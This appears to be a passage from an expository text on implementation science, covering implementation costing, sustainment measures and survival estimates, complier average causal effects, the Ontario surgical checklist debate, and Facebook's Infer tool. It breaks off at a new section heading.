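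Sometimes a method's own requirements prevent its delivery. *Process Evaluation of Individual Placement and Support and Participatory Workplace Intervention* describes a Dutch trial that combined IPS with a second intervention, which job coaches could use only once a client had a workplace. Most clients assigned to this intervention never received it, often because they did not start work during the study, so the researchers could not draw conclusions about its fidelity. More training in the workplace intervention would not have helped the coaches deliver it to clients without jobs.

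## Implementation cost and sustainability

Training, site visits and supervision help staff deliver a method properly, but this support costs money, and staff may stop using the method when it ends. The 2011 taxonomy treats these concerns as two outcomes, implementation cost and sustainability.

It defines implementation cost as the cost impact of an implementation effort, which depends on three things:

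- **The intervention.** A complicated treatment costs more to deliver than a simple one.
- **The implementation strategy.** A year of coaching costs more than posting a guideline to every clinic.
- **The setting.** A large hospital has different overheads from a therapist who works alone.

Gold, McDermott and colleagues (2022), in *Cost data in implementation science*, recommend keeping the cost of the implementation strategy separate from the cost of the intervention. Suppose a training programme leads hospitals to give a clot-dissolving drug to more stroke patients. The training is an implementation cost, the extra spending on the drug is an intervention cost, and any later saving on rehabilitation is what they call a downstream cost. If researchers added the training and drug costs together, training that doubled the use of the drug would look more expensive than training that changed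 nothing. The extra computing power that an AI safety filter needs would likewise be an intervention cost.

### One-off and recurring costs, and who bears them

Cheng, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2025), in *A pragmatic approach to estimating the cost to deliver and participate*, costed audit and feedback, in which an outside team collects data on each clinic's performance and reports it back to the clinic. The strategy was part of a trial to expand access to medication for opioid addiction in 64 addiction programmes and primary care clinics. Setting it up cost $32,266, and running it cost $4,231 per clinic per year.

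The team delivering the strategy accounted for 99% of the set-up cost. But 63% of the recurring cost, or about $2,670 per clinic per year, came from the clinics' own participation, such as the time staff spent reporting data and discussing the results. The delivery team and the clinics often have different funders. A state might pay for the outside team, for instance, while each clinic pays its own staff. A report that gave only the cost of delivery would leave clinics unprepared for most of the recurring cost. As more clinics join, the set-up cost is also spread across them, whereas the total recurring cost grows with every clinic and every year.

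Staff time is an implementation cost that is easy to overlook because nobody sends an invoice for it. A clinician who spends an hour in a workshop can't spend that hour with clients, and economists call the value of that lost client time an opportunity cost. Gold and colleagues warn against ignoring even 10 to 15 minutes of extra work for primary care providers, who already spend an hour or two on documentation each night. *Cost analysis in implementation studies of evidence-based practices for mental health*, a review of 18 studies, found only two that measured the income agencies lost when clinicians spent time on implementation instead of billable work.

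Implementation cost is harder to measure in a trial, because some of the work is research that an ordinary clinic would not repeat. Cheng and colleagues left out time spent collecting data purely for research. When someone overqualified did a task because it was part of a trial, the team costed it at the typical wage for a person with the required qualifications.

### A costing method, step by step

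Cidav, Mandell and colleagues (2020), in *A pragmatic method for costing implementation strategies using time-driven activity-based costing*, adapted a method from business accounting. It has five steps:

1. List every action in the strategy, who performs it and when.
2. Find out how often each action happens and how long it takes, then multiply to get each person's total hours.
3. Work out what an hour of each person's time costs. For employees, this is annual salary and benefits divided by 2,080 working hours.
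4. List expenses that don't depend on time, such as travel, materials and software.
5. Multiply the hours by the hourly costs, then add everything up.

With this method, staff don't have to keep a diary of their work, because researchers can get many of the figures from training schedules or the timestamps on recorded calls. Researchers can fill in the table from the plan and later replace the planned figures with actual ones. Unplanned phone calls and emails still require logs or surveys. Researchers also have to decide when implementation begins, which people interviewed for *Challenges and recommendations for collecting and quantifying implementation costs in practice* found unclear.

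Cidav and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for a primary care practice that introduces two psychotherapies. The total cost is $39,370, of which $33,660 is staff time. Staff time for the two-day training workshop costs $5,200, compared with $13,280 for remote consultation with an expert, so a manager who budgeted only for the workshop would badly underestimate the total. Adding up the figures by role gives $19,435 for the practice's own clinicians and administrator, about half the total.

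The total cost of implementation doesn't show what the money achieved. For example, if an agency wants its 40 therapists to use a new therapy, a trainer might run a six-hour workshop twice, with half the therapists at each session, and then hold monthly coaching calls with ten of them for a year.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer prepares the workshop | 20 hours × $60 | $1,200 |
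| Trainer runs the workshop twice | 2 × 6 hours × $60 | $720 |
| Therapists attend | 40 × 6 hours × $50 | $12,000 |
| Trainer leads the coaching calls | 12 × 1 hour × $60 | $720 |
| Ten therapists join each call | 10 × 12 × 1 hour × $50 | $6,000 |
| Printed materials | | $360 |
| Total | | $21,000 |

At the end of the year, 24 therapists use the therapy. At a similar agency with 40 therapists and no training or coaching, 10 do.

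cost per additional user = extra cost of the strategy ÷ extra users

The strategy added 14 users at a total cost of $21,000, or $1,500 each. Dividing by all 24 users would give $875, but ten of them would probably have used the therapy anyway. Counting only the trainer and the materials would give $214 per added user, but would leave out $18,000 of the therapists' time.

The same calculation can show whether part of a strategy is worth its cost. If the workshop alone would have brought the number of users to 20, it added ten for $14,280, or $1,428 each. Coaching then added four more for $6,720, or $1,680 each. These figures exclude the cost of delivering the therapy to clients and don't show whether the therapy helps anyone.

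### Cost as a cause and as an outcome

Cost can be either a cause or an outcome of implementation, depending on how researchers define it, so Damschroder and colleagues did not give it a fixed place in their list of outcomes. Cost often determines whether an agency adopts a therapy. Cidav and colleagues describe concern about cost as the most significant barrier to implementing proven practices, and the hardest to change.

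The cost a director expects before deciding whether to adopt a method may influence that decision. The amount the agency then spends on training and coaching results from its effort to implement the method, so it fits the 2011 definition of an implementation outcome. That spending can in turn influence later decisions. Other clinics may use the first clinics' spending as their estimate when deciding whether to adopt the method, and a clinic may stop using it in the second year because of the first year's bill. To avoid confusing causes with outcomes, a study can report whether a figure is an estimate or actual spending, and when the researchers obtained it.

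Cost is an unusual outcome because a low figure isn't necessarily good. An agency could cut its implementation cost to almost nothing by cancelling the training. The figure is informative only alongside what the agency got for the money, such as adoption or fidelity.

### Likely use and observed use

In the example above, each additional user cost $1,500 in the first year. If therapists at the first agency then lose interest and its lead over the other agency falls from 14 users to 7, the agency will have spent $3,000 for each additional therapist who still uses the therapy.

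The 2011 taxonomy defines sustainability as the extent to which a setting maintains a new treatment or makes it part of stable operations. Signs include permanent funding in place of a temporary grant, a line in the annual budget, and use in every part of the organisation, which overlaps with penetration.

Damschroder and colleagues distinguish sustainability, the likelihood that a setting will deliver the intervention over the long term, from sustainment, the extent to which it actually does. The taxonomy uses only the term "sustainability", but its 2011 definition describes what they call sustainment. Moullin, Sklar and colleagues (2021), in *Provider REport of Sustainment Scale (PRESS)*, define sustainability slightly differently, as whether the conditions for continued use are in place. A clinic might drop a therapy despite having secure funding and trained staff, or keep using it without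 either. Stopping isn't always a failure, since a clinic may have found a better treatment.

### How the time chosen changes the result

*Minimal progress toward sustainment* (Dopp, Bongard and colleagues, 2025) studied the Adolescent Community Reinforcement Approach (A-CRA), a treatment for young people with alcohol or drug problems. Staff at 66 American organisations that had introduced A-CRA with federal funding said whether their organisation still delivered it and, if not, when it had stopped.

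When Dopp and colleagues interviewed staff, some organisations had lost their funding only recently and others more than four years earlier. They therefore used survival analysis, which includes each organisation only for as long as researchers could observe it. For each period, they multiplied the share of organisations that kept going by the estimate for the previous period.

| Time since funding ended | Organisations observed | Stopped | Estimated share still delivering |
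|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 19 | 71% |
| 1–12 months | 47 | 5 | 64% |
| 13–24 months | 36 | 6 | 53% |
| 25–36 months | 30 | 8 | 39% |
| 37–48 months | 21 | 0 | 39% |
| 49–57 months | 7 | 1 | 33% |

In the first year, for example, 42 of 47 organisations kept using A-CRA, which reduces the estimated sustainment rate from 71% to 64% (0.712 × 42/47). After three years the rate is 39%. The final estimate of 33% is imprecise because it depends on only seven organisations, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 48%. All the estimates may be somewhat high, because the organisations that did not take part had fewer certified clinicians, and organisations with fewer were more likely to stop.

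Timing can also distort comparisons between studies. *Associations between implementation characteristics and evidence-based practice sustainment* (Hunter, Han and colleagues, 2015) found that 46 of 68 organisations (68%) in an earlier group still delivered A-CRA when researchers interviewed their staff. In the 2025 study, 27 of 66 (41%) did. But most of the 46 organisations had lost their funding no more than about a year before their interviews. When Dopp and colleagues compared the two groups at equal times since funding ended, they found no significant difference. They also found no sign of improvement, despite a decade of research on how to sustain such treatments.

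### What counts as still using it

The 2015 and 2025 studies recorded sustainment only as yes or no, so an organisation that gave A-CRA to a few clients could count as sustaining it. Hunter, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting evidence-based treatment sustainment*, instead scored 78 organisations on ten core elements of the treatment, including the number of sessions, the supervision of clinicians and the share of young clients who received it. Most of these organisations had also taken part in the 2015 study. On average, they kept about half of the elements. About 40% of their young clients received A-CRA, and 35% of their clinicians were certified in it.

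A graded score also has problems. Organisations that stopped delivering A-CRA within a year still averaged 5.5 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for those that continued for longer. Some scores for the organisations that stopped may date from before they did so, but the score also includes staff knowledge and supervision, which can continue after the treatment ends. Organisations that continued for longer scored lower on how often clinicians received supervision, so they may have kept the treatment going at lower quality.

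A looser definition can produce a much higher rate. The 2017 paper cites a study of the employment programme Individual Placement and Support that reported 96% sustainment. That study counted a site as sustaining the programme if it still had staff and active clients, provided services and followed the programme's core principles. The definitions differ, and the employment programme also had broader funding from states and counties, so the two rates can't be used to compare the programmes fairly.

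The definition of sustainability also affects which factors appear to matter. Organisations in the 2015 study were more likely to stop delivering A-CRA if their staff found it complicated, but complexity had no clear relationship with the ten-element score. Community partnerships were related to the score, but not clearly to whether organisations stopped delivering A-CRA.

A site that has stopped using a practice may have discontinued it permanently or only put it on hold. *Sustainment of diverse evidence-informed practices disseminated in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA)* describes a survey used by the US Veterans Health Administration that records these as separate categories. Sites also report how likely they are to use the practice in future, which keeps predictions separate from the record of current use.

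### Three instruments

Two of the main instruments measure conditions that should help an organisation continue, and the third measures continued use.

| Instrument | What respondents rate | Length and scale | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program Sustainability Assessment Tool (PSAT) | Environmental support, funding stability, partnerships, organisational capacity, programme evaluation, programme adaptation, communications and strategic planning | 40 statements, or 24 in the short form, from 1 to 7 | 0.85 to 0.94 (short form 0.82 to 0.91) |
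| Clinical Sustainability Assessment Tool (CSAT) | Engaged staff and leaders, engaged partners, organisational readiness, workflow integration, implementation and training, monitoring and evaluation, and outcomes and effectiveness | 35 statements, or 21 in the short form, from 1 to 7 | 0.86 to 0.94 (short form 0.84 to 0.92) |
| Provider REport of Sustainment Scale (PRESS) | Whether staff use the practice as much as possible when appropriate, keep using it as circumstances change, and treat it as routine | 3 statements, from 0 to 4 | 0.95 |

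*The Program Sustainability Assessment Tool* (Luke, Calhoun and colleagues, 2014) introduced the PSAT, which was developed with 592 managers and staff from 252 public health programmes. The alphas for the full version come from *Assessing the sustainability capacity of evidence-based programs in community and health settings* (Bacon, Malone and colleagues, 2022), which analysed ratings of 2,892 programmes. Funding stability had the lowest average, 3.97 out of 7, and programme adaptation the highest, 5.23. A programme's eight separate scores are therefore more useful for planning than its overall average, which could be high even if the programme were about to lose its funding.

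The CSAT covers similar areas for hospitals and clinics. *Lowering the burden* (Malone, Prewitt and colleagues, 2024) shortened both tools by dropping two of the five statements in each area. Its alphas for the short forms come from people's answers to the full versions, so they don't show how people respond when they see only the shorter list.

*Advancing the pragmatic measurement of sustainment* points out that the PSAT requires knowledge of funding and planning that frontline staff often lack. Moullin and colleagues designed the PRESS for staff who deliver a practice and their supervisors. They tested it with 527 people working with four practices. The average score was 3.64 for a child welfare programme that staff had delivered for at least five years, and 1.89 for a newer treatment for children with autism. One would expect the older programme to score higher, but the two practices also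 differed in other ways.

The PRESS's high alpha doesn't show that the answers are accurate, since staff may overstate their use of a practice, as clinicians in the Philadelphia therapy study did. The words "when appropriate" are also open to interpretation, so a team that thinks a therapy suits one client in twenty, and gives it only to those clients, could report the maximum score with a penetration of 5%. Moullin and colleagues removed two draft statements because they concerned fidelity, so a high score doesn't show that staff still deliver the practice properly.

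Conditions and use are not always easy to separate. *Psychometric properties of the Clinical Sustainability Assessment Tool (CSAT) short form* quotes the CSAT statement "the practice is built into the clinical workflow", which is close to the PRESS statement that a practice is routine. If CSAT and PRESS scores correlated, part of the correlation would come from asking nearly the same question twice.

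### Do the scores predict continued use?

Bacon and colleagues had no data on which programmes continued, so they could not test whether PSAT scores predict continuation. According to *Using qualitative comparative analysis to uncover multiple pathways to program sustainment*, few studies using the PSAT have tested this, and the main exception is the 2017 study of A-CRA. In that study, researchers tested six PSAT areas and found that all six were associated with keeping more of the treatment's core elements. Dopp and colleagues tested all eight areas against the yes-or-no measure and found clear associations for funding stability, programme evaluation and strategic planning. Funding stability is the only area with a clear association in all three A-CRA studies.

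However, these associations do not show that PSAT scores can predict sustainment. In the 2025 study, staff completed the PSAT after the funding had ended, when 39 of the 66 organisations had already stopped delivering A-CRA. People who had watched a programme close would naturally rate its funding as unstable. The 2017 study used ratings from the first 18 months after support ended, but some came from the same survey rounds as the sustainment measurements. A proper test would collect PSAT scores while every organisation still had funding and then follow the organisations for several years. The PRESS has a similar gap, since Moullin and colleagues left later research to test whether its scores predict benefits to clients.

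### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the result managers care about, while a lagging indicator shows a change only after a delay. Acceptability, for example, may be a leading indicator of penetration. Proctor and colleagues thought that leading indicators could help managers guide implementation, and that knowing which indicators lag could keep them from overreacting to slow progress.

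Nobody can measure sustainment until time has passed. The organisations in the 2017 study had received three years of support, so a funder who wanted to know whether they were still using A-CRA three years after the support ended would have to wait six years from the start, when it would be too late to change the original training.

An early measurement is a leading indicator only if it predicts the later result, and the evidence that the PSAT does this is weak. Staffing at the end of the grant looks more promising in the A-CRA research. In the 2025 study, organisations that continued the treatment had an average of 2.5 certified clinicians when funding ended, compared with about 1 at those that stopped. However, nineteen of the organisations had already stopped by the time funding ended, so the count was not an early warning for them. The difference in staffing was similar in the 2015 study.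 In the 2017 study, organisations that lost more supervisors also kept less of the treatment.

One organisation that stopped delivering A-CRA shows how the delay can arise. The clinicians it had trained under the grant trained one or two colleagues, but as people left, the organisation could no longer train replacements. A manager who tracked the number of certified staff could have seen the problem while the organisation still delivered A-CRA and had someone who could train others.

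## Telling a method that fails from one that goes unused

When a method gives disappointing results, measures of use can help evaluators decide whether to blame the method or the way people used it. The inference has three premises:

1. Evaluators know how much good the method does when people use it properly, usually from trials.
2. They have measured how many people in the new setting received the method, and how much of it providers delivered.
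3. With proper use, the method would do as much good in the new setting as it did in the trials.

From these premises, evaluators can work out how much benefit to expect from the amount of use they found. If the actual benefit is about that size, poor use is enough to explain why it falls short of the trial results. If the actual benefit is much smaller, the method is helping the people who receive it less than expected from the trials. Evaluators also need a sound estimate of the actual benefit, which usually means comparing people who had access to the method with similar people who did not.

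The third premise matters most when use is low. If nearly everyone received the method in full and hardly anyone benefited, evaluators can conclude that it does not work in that setting, which Proctor and colleagues call an intervention failure. If few people received it, evaluators have little evidence of how well it works there. That is a reason not to blame the method yet, but the belief that better use would have helped still depends on trials done elsewhere. Damschroder and colleagues cautiously write that a method wrongly called ineffective "may" have met expectations if staff had implemented it properly.

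### The arithmetic

If partial delivery does nothing, the calculation is:

expected benefit = benefit of full delivery × share of eligible people who receive the method × share of recipients who get it in full

In the earlier example of 100 sites, 30% of eligible clients received a therapy, because 60% of the sites adopted it and half the eligible clients at those sites received it. Suppose the therapy prevents a relapse in 10 of every 100 clients who receive it in full, has no effect on other clients, and is delivered in full to 60% of recipients. Relapses among all eligible clients should fall by 1.8 percentage points (10 × 0.30 × 0.60). If evaluators observe that fall, incomplete use explains the whole gap between 1.8 points and the 10 points expected if every eligible client received the full therapy.

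Dividing the observed fall by the share of clients who received the full therapy gives the effect among those clients. The same fall therefore implies a smaller effect if more clients received it.

| Share of eligible clients who get the full therapy | Expected fall in relapses | Observed fall | Implied fall among those clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points | 10 points |
| 30% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points | 6 points |
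| 90% | 9.0 points | 1.8 points | 2 points |

In the last row, use was nearly perfect, but the therapy had only a fifth of the effect the trials predicted. In the middle row, both use and the therapy's effect fell short, and there is no single correct way to divide the shortfall between them. Getting the full therapy to every client would raise the benefit from 1.8 to 6 points, a gain of 4.2. Restoring the therapy's effect to 10 without improving use would raise the benefit to 3 points, a gain of 1.2. Doing both would gain 8.2 points, more than the two separate gains combined. Asking what each repair would add and cost is therefore more useful than asking what percentage of the failure was due to poor use.

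These results assume that partial delivery does nothing. Suppose instead that the full therapy prevents 8 relapses per 100 clients and a partial version prevents 3. With 18% of clients getting the full version and 12% getting a partial one, the overall fall is again 1.8 points (8 × 0.18 + 3 × 0.12). An evaluator who ignored the partial version would estimate the full therapy's effect at 10 points (1.8 ÷ 0.18) instead of 8.

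Errors in measuring use can do more damage. If therapists report that 90% of clients got the full therapy when only 18% did, the evaluator will calculate an effect of 2 for a therapy whose real effect is 10 points, and may recommend dropping it.

Low use also makes a result less informative about the method. Suppose the data are compatible with any overall fall from 0.3 to 3.3 points. If 90% of clients got the full therapy, its effect among them is between 0.3 and 3.7 points, which rules out the 10 points found in the trials. If 18% did, its effect could be anywhere from 1.7 to 18.3 points, a range that includes both the trial result and an effect of only 2 points.

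### When users differ from non-users

The calculation also assumes that clients who receive the therapy would otherwise have done about as well as those who don't. This is often false, because people who take up a treatment may be healthier or better organised, and providers may offer it to their easier cases. A trial that randomises who is offered the method can remove much of this bias, even though people then choose whether to use it.

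In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 people in each arm, some people would use the method whether or not they were offered it, for example by finding it elsewhere, and others would never use it.

| Type of person | Number in each arm | Bad events without the offer | Bad events with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the method either way | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Uses it only with the offer | 200 | 30 | 10 |
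| Never uses it | 750 | 165 | 165 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 180 |

Evaluators can't tell which type each person is. They can see that 25% of people with the offer used the method, compared with 5% of those without it. Because chance decided who got the offer, the arms should contain about the same mix of people, so the difference of 20 percentage points is the share whom the offer persuaded. The offer made no difference to what anyone else did, so the people it persuaded must account for the whole difference in bad events:

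effect among people persuaded = effect of the offer ÷ difference in uptake between the arms

The offer reduced bad events from 20% to 18%, or by 2 percentage points. Dividing that by 0.20, the share of people who use the method if they get the offer but not otherwise, gives a reduction of 10 percentage points among those people. Statisticians call them "compliers" and call the result the complier average causal effect.

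Comparing users with non-users would overstate the method's effect. Among people offered the method, 15 of the 250 users (6%) had a bad event, compared with 165 of the 750 non-users (22%). Much of this 16-point gap exists because the non-users were at higher risk to begin with.

The formula has assumptions of its own:

| Assumption | What could break it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decides who gets the offer | Managers give the offer to their best-run clinics first | Too high |
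| The offer changes results only by getting people to use the method | Training in the method also improves other care | Too high |
| The offer puts nobody off | A mandate annoys some staff who would have used the method voluntarily, and they refuse | Could be too high or too low |
| One person's use does not affect another person's results | A team learns a good habit from using the method and applies it to patients in the other arm | Too low |

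The offer must also change uptake by a reasonable amount. If it raises uptake by only two percentage points, a half-point error in the estimated effect of the offer becomes a 25-point error in the final estimate (0.5 ÷ 0.02).

A trial of this kind measures the method's effect in the new setting, so evaluators don't have to rely on an estimate from elsewhere. If the effect among people persuaded to use the method is close to the original trial result, the method still works for them, and low uptake explains the small overall benefit. If the effect is much smaller, getting more people like them to use it won't achieve much.

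However, the estimate covers only those people. In the example, three-quarters of people never used the method, and they had a higher rate of bad events than the compliers had without it. They might gain more from the method because they are at greater risk, or less because their problems are harder to treat. A manager who raised uptake to 90% with a mandate could not assume the new users would also gain 10 points.

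### Why multiplying works better than adding

Proctor and colleagues suggested judging effectiveness and implementation outcomes together, and modelled implementation success as effectiveness plus implementation outcomes. The plus sign may mean little more than that decision-makers should consider both, but treating it as literal addition can lead to bad decisions.

Suppose an administrator scores two methods from 0 to 10 on effectiveness and on use, then adds the scores. The first prevents 10 bad events per 100 recipients but reaches 10% of eligible people, so it scores 10 + 1 = 11. The second prevents 5 per 100 recipients and reaches 50%, so it scores 5 + 5 = 10. The first method has the higher total, although it prevents only 1 bad event per 100 eligible people and the second prevents 2.5. A method that scored 10 on effectiveness but that nobody used would also total 10, the same as the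 second method.

Adding the scores together also makes wider use of a useless treatment look like progress. And because the total includes effectiveness, readers can't tell from a low score whether the treatment or its implementation is at fault, which is the distinction the taxonomy was meant to draw.

Other researchers multiply. National Academies' *The Evidence for Violence Prevention Across the Lifespan and Around the World* (2014), a workshop summary, gives this formula:

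effective innovations × effective implementation × enabling contexts = socially significant outcomes

The National Implementation Research Network's *Active Implementation Practice and Science* (2016) points out that if any factor is zero, so is the product. Damschroder and colleagues list two similar measures from RE-AIM: "recipient impact", which is reach multiplied by effectiveness, and "setting impact", which is adoption multiplied by implementation.

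The three-factor formula is a better guide than a sum, but it's hard to put numbers into. Context also affects results partly through implementation. If an unsupportive manager halves the number of clients who receive a therapy, a measure of use already includes that loss, and multiplying by a low score for context would count it twice. A score for acceptability would cause the same problem, because acceptability matters to clients largely by affecting whether anyone uses the method. It does make sense, however, to subtract a method's cost from the value of its benefits once both are in the same units.

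Multiplying average use by average effect can also mislead. Imagine two clinics of the same size. One gives a therapy to 90% of its clients and prevents 2 relapses per 100 recipients, while the other gives it to 10% and prevents 10 per 100. Average use is 50% and the clinics' average effect is 6, so multiplying them gives 3 relapses prevented per 100 clients. The actual figure is 1.4, the average of 1.8 at the first clinic and 1.0 at the second. The correct calculation multiplies average use by the average effect among recipients, which is 2.8 per 100 because most recipients attended the clinic where the therapy did less.

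### Surgical checklists again

Ontario's experience with surgical checklists is hard to interpret because none of the three premises is secure.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) estimated the checklist's effect by comparing 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced it with 3,955 different patients treated afterwards. Deaths fell by 47%. But according to *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, a newsletter from Patient Safety Solutions, staff didn't follow every item, and people have debated whether the checklist or an accompanying change in culture was responsible. Proper use would cut deaths by more than 47% if incomplete use limited the results, but the checklist's own effect was smaller if a change in culture caused part of the fall.

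Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) argued in a later commentary, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, that the 47% reduction in deaths was implausibly large. It exceeded the combined effect of the checklist's separate parts, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery.

The Ontario study can't separate use from effect, but it rules out one combination of the two. Urbach and colleagues' results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. Deaths were rare, so changes in the odds are nearly the same as changes in the risk.

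Suppose that proper use of the checklist cuts deaths by 47%, and that teams use it properly for a typical mix of patients. Even a 20% fall across the province would then mean that teams used it properly in only about 43% of operations (20 ÷ 47). If teams instead used it properly in 98% of operations, as the hospitals' compliance reports imply, it could have cut deaths by about 20% at most. Either the reports greatly overstated proper use, or the checklist did much less in Ontario than in the 2009 study, or both.

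The same calculation is less reliable for complications. The Norwegian trial found a relative fall of about 38%, while Ontario's results are consistent with a fall of at most about 10%, which would imply proper use in roughly a quarter of operations. But Urbach and colleagues took complications from administrative records, which they acknowledge may have obscured changes. Those records showed complications in under 4% of operations before the checklist, compared with 19.9% in the Norwegian hospitals, so the two studies probably counted different things.

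Some details of the Ontario study weaken the case for blaming poor use of the checklist. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had a special intervention or educational programme to introduce it. Hospitals that adopted it early, and so may have been more enthusiastic, did no better than the others. The results were also similar when the researchers compared longer periods, which makes it less likely that they looked too soon. But an educational programme could have been brief, and early adoption is an imperfect sign of enthusiasm.

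More studies of patients' results would not settle the question. Another comparison, of nearly 29,000 operations on children in Ontario, found complications in 4.08% before the checklist and 4.12% after. This is more evidence that patients did not benefit, but it doesn't show how often teams used the checklist properly.

Only observation in Ontario's operating theatres at the time could have supplied the missing figure. Researchers have since observed checklist use elsewhere. Colorado hospitals reported that using the checklist was standard practice, but direct observation showed that compliance fell short and varied between surgical specialties. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) describes the quality improvement initiative, in which trained team members at ten hospitals recorded compliance with each component and the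 hospitals submitted 854 observations. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) describes a study at a university hospital in Graz, where independent observers followed all three phases of the checklist and rated compliance on a four-point scale. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019) combined observation with staff interviews at a hospital in Basel two years after it introduced the checklist.

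The Colorado results make Ontario's near-perfect reports harder to believe, but they don't show how often teams in Ontario actually used the checklist. Some later studies also rely on self-report rather than observers. In *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022) had 15 hospital sites record, for at least 200 operations each, whether their teams had applied each section of the checklist. These self-reports are more detailed than a single percentage for the whole checklist.

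### Which patients get the checklist

Even with perfect records of use, comparing patients who had the full checklist with patients who did not would be misleading. An example is the Dutch hospital where staff completed the checklist for 39% of operations. Urbach and colleagues report how the odds of death there compared with the odds before the hospital introduced the checklist.

| Checklist use in the later period | Change in the odds of death |
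|---|---|
| Completed in full | 77% lower |
| Partly completed | 16% higher, which could be due to chance |
| Not completed | 57% higher |

These results probably exaggerate how well the checklist works when teams complete it. Nobody at the hospital used the checklist in the earlier period either, so skipping it can't explain why patients in the last row did so much worse than earlier patients. The more likely explanation is that they were sicker. In their commentary, Urbach and colleagues note that when teams leave out the checklist, it is usually for high-risk patients, such as those having emergency surgery. The patients who got the full checklist would then have been healthier than average.

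This objection applies to any study that compares users with non-users, however accurately it measures use. Random assignment can answer it, at least for people whose behaviour an offer changes. The commentary recommends randomising whole hospitals instead of patients, or using a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital gets the intervention but at different times. Ontario's hospitals introduced their checklists between June 2008 and September 2010. If the province had chosen the starting dates at random, researchers could have estimated the effect of introducing the checklist much more reliably. With observers in a sample of operations, they could also have estimated how much its introduction increased its use.

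Without such evidence, people's conclusions may depend on what they already believed. Urbach and colleagues write that many critics assumed poor implementation was to blame, and that few considered whether the checklist was ineffective. Some of the critics who disputed the study's methods in a response published by Longwoods had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada. They had relevant experience, but also a reason to prefer an explanation that did not fault the checklist.

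Use is never perfect, so almost any bad result can be blamed on poor use. Evaluators can guard against this by stating in advance what they will count as proper use, how they will measure it and what result would count against the method. For example, evaluators in Ontario could have announced that they would conclude the checklist had little effect there if observers found proper use in at least 80% of operations and deaths fell by less than 10%.

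### When the setting changes the effect

A method can do less good in a new setting even when everyone uses it properly. North American hospitals had monitored patients' oxygen levels during surgery for decades before the checklist, and accreditation bodies had long required staff to verify patients' identities and mark the site of the operation. A checklist can't add much by reminding teams to do what they already do. If teams forget a vital step in 40% of operations in one country and 5% in another, a perfect reminder could prevent only an eighth as many omissions per operation in the second country.

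In such a case the third premise is false, and evaluators using the usual arithmetic would blame poor use for a shortfall that better use could not fix. The problem is common because conditions often change along with the quality of delivery. *Opportunities to Improve the Implementation of Relational Health Interventions*, a review of programmes for children and families, notes that effects are often smaller in real-world trials than in tightly controlled ones, and that both the quality of implementation and the effects can decline as a programme spreads. When both decline together, evaluators can't assume that poorer implementation caused the smaller effects.

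The best response is to measure the effect again in the new setting. Researchers could choose 20 clinics there, give a randomly selected ten enough support to deliver the method nearly in full, and compare their clients' outcomes with those at the other ten. If the method again prevents about 10 bad events per 100 recipients, it works in the new setting too, and poor use is the likely reason for disappointing results elsewhere in that setting. If it prevents only 2 despite excellent delivery, the setting has reduced its effect. Such a trial costs more than borrowing a figure from an earlier one, but much less than rolling out a method everywhere on a false assumption.

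The importance of context is not a reason to merge fidelity and clients' results into one score. Some researchers argue that in complex settings one can only measure success as a whole, taking implementation, the service system and clients together. Parolini, Tan and Shlonsky cite this view in a conference abstract in *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference* (2017), but they propose a more useful approach. They model the whole system, linking each part of the implementation effort to its results and representing barriers such as low fidelity directly. They tested the idea on a simulated population based on child welfare research. A model like this still needs separate figures for fidelity and for clients' results.

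### Facebook's ignored bug reports

Developers' use of Facebook's Infer changed greatly while the method stayed much the same. Infer is a static analysis tool, which looks for likely bugs in a program's code without running the program. At first, the Infer team ran it once a night on all the code for Facebook's Android app. Team members looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers they thought best able to fix them. The developers acted on almost none of them.

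The team then had Infer check each code change when a developer submitted it for colleagues to review. Infer posted its findings as comments in the review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the issues. In another account, Facebook put the rate at around 80%.

Infer used the same analysis in both attempts and had the same rate of false alarms, which the team believed was below 20%. Someone who counted only the fixes from the first attempt would have wrongly concluded that Infer was useless. If 20% of the reports were false alarms and developers ignored those, a fix rate of 70% would mean that they fixed 70 of every 80 real problems, or nearly nine in ten.

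Facebook's developers gave two reasons for the difference. First, a report about old code interrupts a developer's current work, and it takes time to remember how the old code works. During a review, the developer is already thinking about the code. Second, it can be hard to find the right person to fix an old bug, since whoever wrote the code may have moved to other work or left the company. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes how reports that arrive after code has become part of the main product usually go into a task system, where one engineer can have hundreds of tasks waiting and an important report can get lost among trivial ones.

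Speed therefore matters as well as accuracy. Infer took about 15 minutes on average to check a change, but checking a whole app could take more than an hour, and the review might be over by then.

One weakness of the comparison is that the team did not assign reports to the two systems at random. The nightly run covered the whole app, while the review comments normally mentioned only problems that a change had introduced. Developers may have had better reason to ignore bugs in old code, since the app had already been working despite them. The first batch was also small, although chance alone could not plausibly explain a jump from almost nothing to over 70%.

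Facebook could test the explanation more cleanly by taking only new bugs and randomly delaying half of the reports until after the review. If developers fixed 70% of the bugs reported promptly and 5% of those reported late, timing would clearly be responsible for the difference.

The same experiment could show whether the fixes prevented crashes. A fix rate measures use, and fixing a bug prevents a crash only if the bug would have caused one. Suppose prompt reporting prevented 13 crashes for every 100 bugs reported. With a 65-point difference in fix rates, that would be 20 crashes prevented for every 100 additional fixes (13 ÷ 0.65). If prompt reporting raised the fix rate but did not reduce crashes, developers would be using Infer with little practical benefit.

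Facebook has some of this more direct evidence for Zoncolan, another of its analysis tools, which looks for security and privacy problems. Facebook calculated that Zoncolan had detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs. That figure is better evidence of the tool's value than a fix rate is, although people might have found some of the same bugs without it.

### When a method is too hard to use

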